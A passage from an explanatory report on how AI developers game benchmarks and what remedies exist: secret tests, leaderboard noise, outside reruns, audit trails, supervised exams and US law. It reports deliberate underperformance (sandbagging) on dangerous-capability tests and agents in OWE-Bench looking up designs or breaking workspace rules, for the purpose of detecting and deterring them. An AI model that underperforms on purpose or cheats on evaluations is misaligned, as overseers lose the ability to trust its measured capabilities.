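where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV is the distance between the tasks' real importance, μ, and the developer's beliefs about the test, π. Suppose coding, medicine and translation deserve weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%. TV is half the sum of the differences, or 0.1. If scores can differ by up to 100 points, the theorem guarantees a loss of no more than 40 points. That is a weak guarantee for beliefs so close to the truth, though the actual loss could be much smaller.

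A score based on one random task would be far too noisy for a leaderboard. With *k* tasks per round, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, but the developer also learns more from each round about what the evaluator tends to ask. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit on the loss reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. The evaluator can counter this by finding and filling gaps in its tests.

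Truong and colleagues simulated the process with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an evaluator who at first knew about only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the developer's training drifted steadily away from what society needed. With them, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which the paper describes as the default for many benchmarks. Faster updating may be hard, since HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

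The argument for secrecy depends on what developers believe a secret test will cover. If a company expects the usual mathematics and coding, it will train for those. Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to audit, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

### Noise, reputation and rewards for low scores

In Chen and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the better-prepared AI always gets the higher score. Real scores include luck, so extra training only improves an AI's chance of overtaking a rival. The expected reward would then rise gradually with training, as in Raman and colleagues' model, which might allow the competition to settle, though possibly with every company spending something on gaming.

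Companies can also benefit from entering the same model more than once, because the scores are noisy. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket. In their analysis, every copy appears on the public leaderboard, unlike in Meta's private testing. When they wrote, Arena's top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. On the chess rating scale, that is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place, so a little luck can move a model several places.

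One proposed rule would have each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the company's order, every model involved gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1195 and the second 1210, both get 1195. If the scores are reversed, the first keeps its 1210. In both cases the company's best result is the first copy's own score, so the second copy adds nothing. Extra copies can still help slightly by changing which opponents the other models face, but the most a company can gain this way shrinks as votes accumulate. The rule wouldn't stop a company from testing variants in private and entering only the best one.

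The risk to a company's reputation could make the honest outcome stable when the cost of training alone does not. In the earlier example, company B spends $6 million to win a place worth an extra $10 million. If it also faced a 30% chance of a scandal costing $15 million, its expected cost would rise to $10.5 million, and it would not game the benchmark. The risk of scandal is a much weaker deterrent to training on the test task, which many developers consider legitimate and outsiders can rarely detect.

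All these models also assume that a higher score never reduces a developer's reward, which is wrong for tests of dangerous abilities if a high score brings restrictions. The effort required would deter few developers from deliberately scoring low on such tests, because making a model fail is usually much easier than making it improve. None of the papers works out what rivals would do in this situation. Tune-before-test might help here too, since a little training undid the sandbagging in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues.

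## Which other remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Secret questions and equal preparation change the test. Evaluators have also tried asking about events that occurred after a model's training ended, rerunning developers' tests themselves, and getting developers to publish more of the evidence behind a score. Legislators have recently proposed making some outside testing compulsory.

### Questions newer than the model

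A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds new questions every month, according to Wohnig and colleagues. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems and groups them by date, so an evaluator can test a model using only problems newer than its training data.

Choosing questions newer than a model's training data matters more than renewing the benchmark regularly. Suppose a benchmark replaces a quarter of its questions each month, and a model's training data ends two months before the test. Half the questions are then old enough to have leaked. If the model can solve 60% of unseen questions and 95% of seen ones, leaked questions could still raise its score by as much as 17.5 points.

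SWE-rebench builds new coding tasks from recent changes to public software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the tasks in the benchmark's February 2026 round, compared with 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, according to AI Productivity. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.3%, compared with 80.6%. AI Productivity treats the drop as a sign of contamination. Contamination may explain part of it, but the new tasks may also be harder.

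Fresh tasks are also scarce. That round had only 57, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, so Opus's three-point lead over Gemini is a difference of fewer than two tasks. When each model had five attempts at every task, Gemini solved 43 and Opus solved 40.

Renewing a benchmark's questions stops models from relying on memorised answers, but it prevents little else. Developers can still study the earlier rounds and train on thousands of similar problems before the next one. The benchmark's makers also have to keep writing questions for as long as anyone uses it. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to keep updating it.

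### Predicting the World Cup

A stricter approach is to ask models to predict future events. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had six leading models predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. For each match, every model received the same prompt, with a file on both teams, the weather, the referee and a bookmaker's handicap line, and could search the web. It then answered seven questions, including the outcome and the exact score. The models made 4,494 predictions in total, including some about the whole tournament.

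The team took three precautions against leaks. The files contained only the results of matches already played, the models answered before kickoff, and the team fixed each prompt before calling any model and kept a copy.

On average, the models predicted 63.9% of match outcomes correctly. Always backing the bookmaker's favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time, and the models backed the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. Because the prompt included the bookmaker's line, the result may mostly reflect how readily the models followed the market.

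The test was less precise than the number of predictions suggests. They all concern one tournament, and the models agreed about the outcome of 76% of the matches. In the two semi-finals, the six models made 12 predictions and got one right. With 104 matches, the standard error of one model's accuracy is nearly 5 percentage points. The best model got 69 outcomes right and the worst got 64. Claude Opus 4.8 won on total points, but when the team resampled the matches, it came first only 53.6% of the time.

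Such a test is uncontaminated because the answers don't exist yet, but this also makes it narrow. Each question needs an uncertain outcome that will be known soon and beyond dispute, which suits football better than software or medicine. The test also can't be repeated, since a model released in August could look up the scores. ForecastBench, an earlier project, keeps adding questions about many kinds of future event, but this means later models face different questions from earlier ones. Asking about the future also doesn't stop a company from entering several models and publicising only the best.

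### When outsiders rerun a test

An outside evaluator can run every model in the same harness, which removes the advantage of a favorable set-up. It can also block some cheating. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI turns off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the bug report, so that a model can't look up the real fix.

Few scores get this treatment. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Outside evaluation is also rare in developers' own documents. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found third-party evaluations in only eight. In 22 of the 40, developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports.

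Published scores can agree well with those from independent tests. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own on the science test GPQA Diamond, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
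| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Of the seven developers that had published their own scores, six reported a higher score than Epoch's. Across all seven, the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used a third party's score that the company endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

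The check could easily have missed modest inflation, because Epoch's test would flag a gap only if it reached about four to six points, depending on the model. Both sides used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions would affect both scores alike, and a test that allowed for this could have detected smaller gaps. GPQA is also a simple multiple-choice test, which leaves little room for tuning the harness. Llama 4 Maverick passed the check even though Meta had entered a different version of it in Chatbot Arena.

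Scores on agent benchmarks vary much more with the set-up. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. An open-weight model's score also depends on which company serves it, because some companies cut answers short or return errors. An independent score can therefore be too low. When Epoch upgraded its own SWE-bench harness in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly.

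Disagreement between two evaluators is weak evidence of dishonesty. Reuel and colleagues found that 94 of 181 groups of comparable scores from more than one organisation (51.9%) differed by more than 5%. By a broader count of models and benchmarks with several reporters, the share was only 7.2%. Some of these gaps will be noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, with the same configuration each time. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If such scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same model will differ by more than five points about half the time. Most benchmarks are probably steadier, since this one has only 95 tasks and a language model rewrites part of the grading rubric for each run.

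Having an outsider rerun a test also doesn't fix the test's flaws, and a model that memorised the answers will still give them. The evaluation company Vals AI ran models on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.00%, or 485 of 500 tasks. OpenAI's February audit had found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on the benchmark, because it is saturated.

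A developer that expects outside reruns can still shift attention to tests that outsiders can't run, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. Ganhotra points to another, an internal coding evaluation on which Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own earlier model.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Epoch AI is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Its largest funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch's list of funders. The same page lists paid or contractual work with companies whose models Epoch tests, including model evaluations with Google DeepMind and an audit of FrontierMath's data with OpenAI. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence in any work it publishes, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements. It also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

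Artificial Analysis charges $417 a month per user for its standard plan, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, and negotiates prices with large organisations. Its *State of AI* report (2025) advertised "AI Launch Support", which offered companies "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation" for a new product. A developer can therefore be a customer of the firm that ranks its model, as with Arena.

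These arrangements don't show that anyone bought a better score. But an evaluator that depends on launch support has to keep companies satisfied enough to return, and one that depends on grants has to satisfy a few donors. Wohnig and colleagues compare the oversight they want for AI with the oversight that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, provides in financial markets. The comparison is awkward because the companies whose debt Moody's rates pay its fees, and before the 2008 financial crisis it gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

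### Publishing the evidence behind a score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also publish a separate score for that part. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks.

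The second score could make a large difference. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar, with a gap of between 32% and 62.5%. Familiar problems may also be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who sees both scores can at least ask how much of it does come from memory.

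Developers already have some of this information. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 results that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that companies know enough to add such a note but still report the headline figure.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, reports a fuller audit, which covered all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard (14 models, each attempting 26 tasks eight times). Eight scores were set to zero, six because a model had looked up a design and two because a model had broken the rules about where it could work. This changed no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Cheating was rare partly because a separate, offline program did the grading and held the hidden answers. The paper cautions that finding no cheating doesn't prove there was none.

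An audit trail mainly prevents hidden errors, undisclosed settings and uncorrected cheating. It takes reviewers' time, and publishing details of the tasks can help the next developer train for them. At present, even the basic settings are usually missing. In the collection of results that Reuel and colleagues built, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have given the settings in documents that the collection missed.

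Even with these measures, a company could disclose results selectively by publishing a perfect audit trail for one run and not mentioning the 26 it dropped. To prevent this, it would have to announce before testing which models, settings and benchmarks it will use, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Supervised exams

Wohnig and colleagues want to run benchmarks like supervised university entrance exams. Organisers would first publish a hash of each question and answer. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it would change if anyone altered a word. Every model would then take the test in the same sealed computing environment, which would record the inputs and outputs. Afterwards the organisers would reveal a random sample of the questions, and outsiders could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them. Reviewers would look for errors and earlier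 leaks, and a proven leak would disqualify the developer. The organisers would replace some of the questions each round.

This would stop a developer from choosing its own settings and make it hard to take the same test 200 times, as Baidu did. But a company that keeps its model on its own servers would have to hand over a copy or let outsiders seal off part of its system, and few would do either willingly. Some reviewers must see the questions in advance and might sell them. Wohnig and colleagues would penalise dishonest reviewers and give less weight to those with poor reputations.

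Their system, PeerBench, is a prototype, so it can't show how well the rules would hold once large sums depended on the results. Even if they held, developers could still train on similar questions, so the exam would complement methods such as tune-before-test rather than replace them.

### Can a misleading score break the law?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Benchmark scores are factual claims, and they have no obvious exemption from these rules.

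Regulators have challenged accuracy claims about narrower AI products. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and the settlement forbids the company to make such claims without reliable evidence. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in the settlement to explain what any metric or benchmark in its marketing meant and how it had calculated the figure.

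Both cases concerned a company's own figures for a specialised product. A public benchmark score for a general-purpose model would be harder to challenge, because it is often true under the conditions of the test, and the dispute would be over what customers took it to mean. A company that advertised the score of a version nobody could buy would have a weaker defence than one that had only chosen a generous harness. Disclosing this in a footnote might not be enough, since the FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading headline.

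Investors face more obstacles. US securities law forbids false statements about important facts, as well as statements that mislead because of what they leave out. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main rule they rely on. A company that tested 27 variants and published one score could argue that it had merely said nothing about the others. Investors would have to prove that the published score was misleading without the other scores, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the score caused their loss. The last point would be especially hard to prove because no one has measured how scores affect valuations.

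### What the pending bills would require

New laws could require tests instead of punishing false claims about them. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet". None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
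|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Evaluators inside a company could see discarded runs and compare the effort put into different tests, which would make it harder for the developer to hide sandbagging. But the proposals target dangerous models, so they would do little to deter a company from inflating its coding score unless the regulator also chose to check its advertising.

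Some states are trying private inspectors. Connecticut passed legislation in May 2026 to establish independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems, according to a press release cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Who pays will matter here too, because if developers can choose and pay their own inspector, they will have a reason to choose a lenient one.

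### Do stricter tests favour rich developers?

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. If a compulsory outside test cost $1 million, it would add 0.1% to the expenses of a developer that spent $1 billion on a model, and 10% for one that spent $10 million. Wohnig and colleagues would open their exam to any serious team that paid for the computing, and argue that small laboratories would then compete on the same footing as large ones, but the fee would take a much larger share of a small laboratory's budget.

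Testing has also become more expensive. Models that reason at length used about 77 million tokens on average to complete Artificial Analysis' set of benchmarks in 2025, compared with 14 million for other models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the expense makes such testing difficult for start-ups and academic laboratories.

This is a good argument against making every developer pay for every test, but a weaker one against strict testing itself, because loose rules also favour rich companies. Meta could enter 27 private variants in Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI could commission its own mathematics benchmark. A small developer with a good model may gain more from a trusted outside score than it pays in fees, especially if buyers have never heard of the company.

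Legislators could limit the burden by requiring tests only for the most capable models, or by paying for the tests from public funds, as governments already do when CAISI or AISI examines a model. A capability threshold would again give developers a motive to score just below it, so the regulator would also need other grounds for ordering a test, such as the amount of computing used in training.
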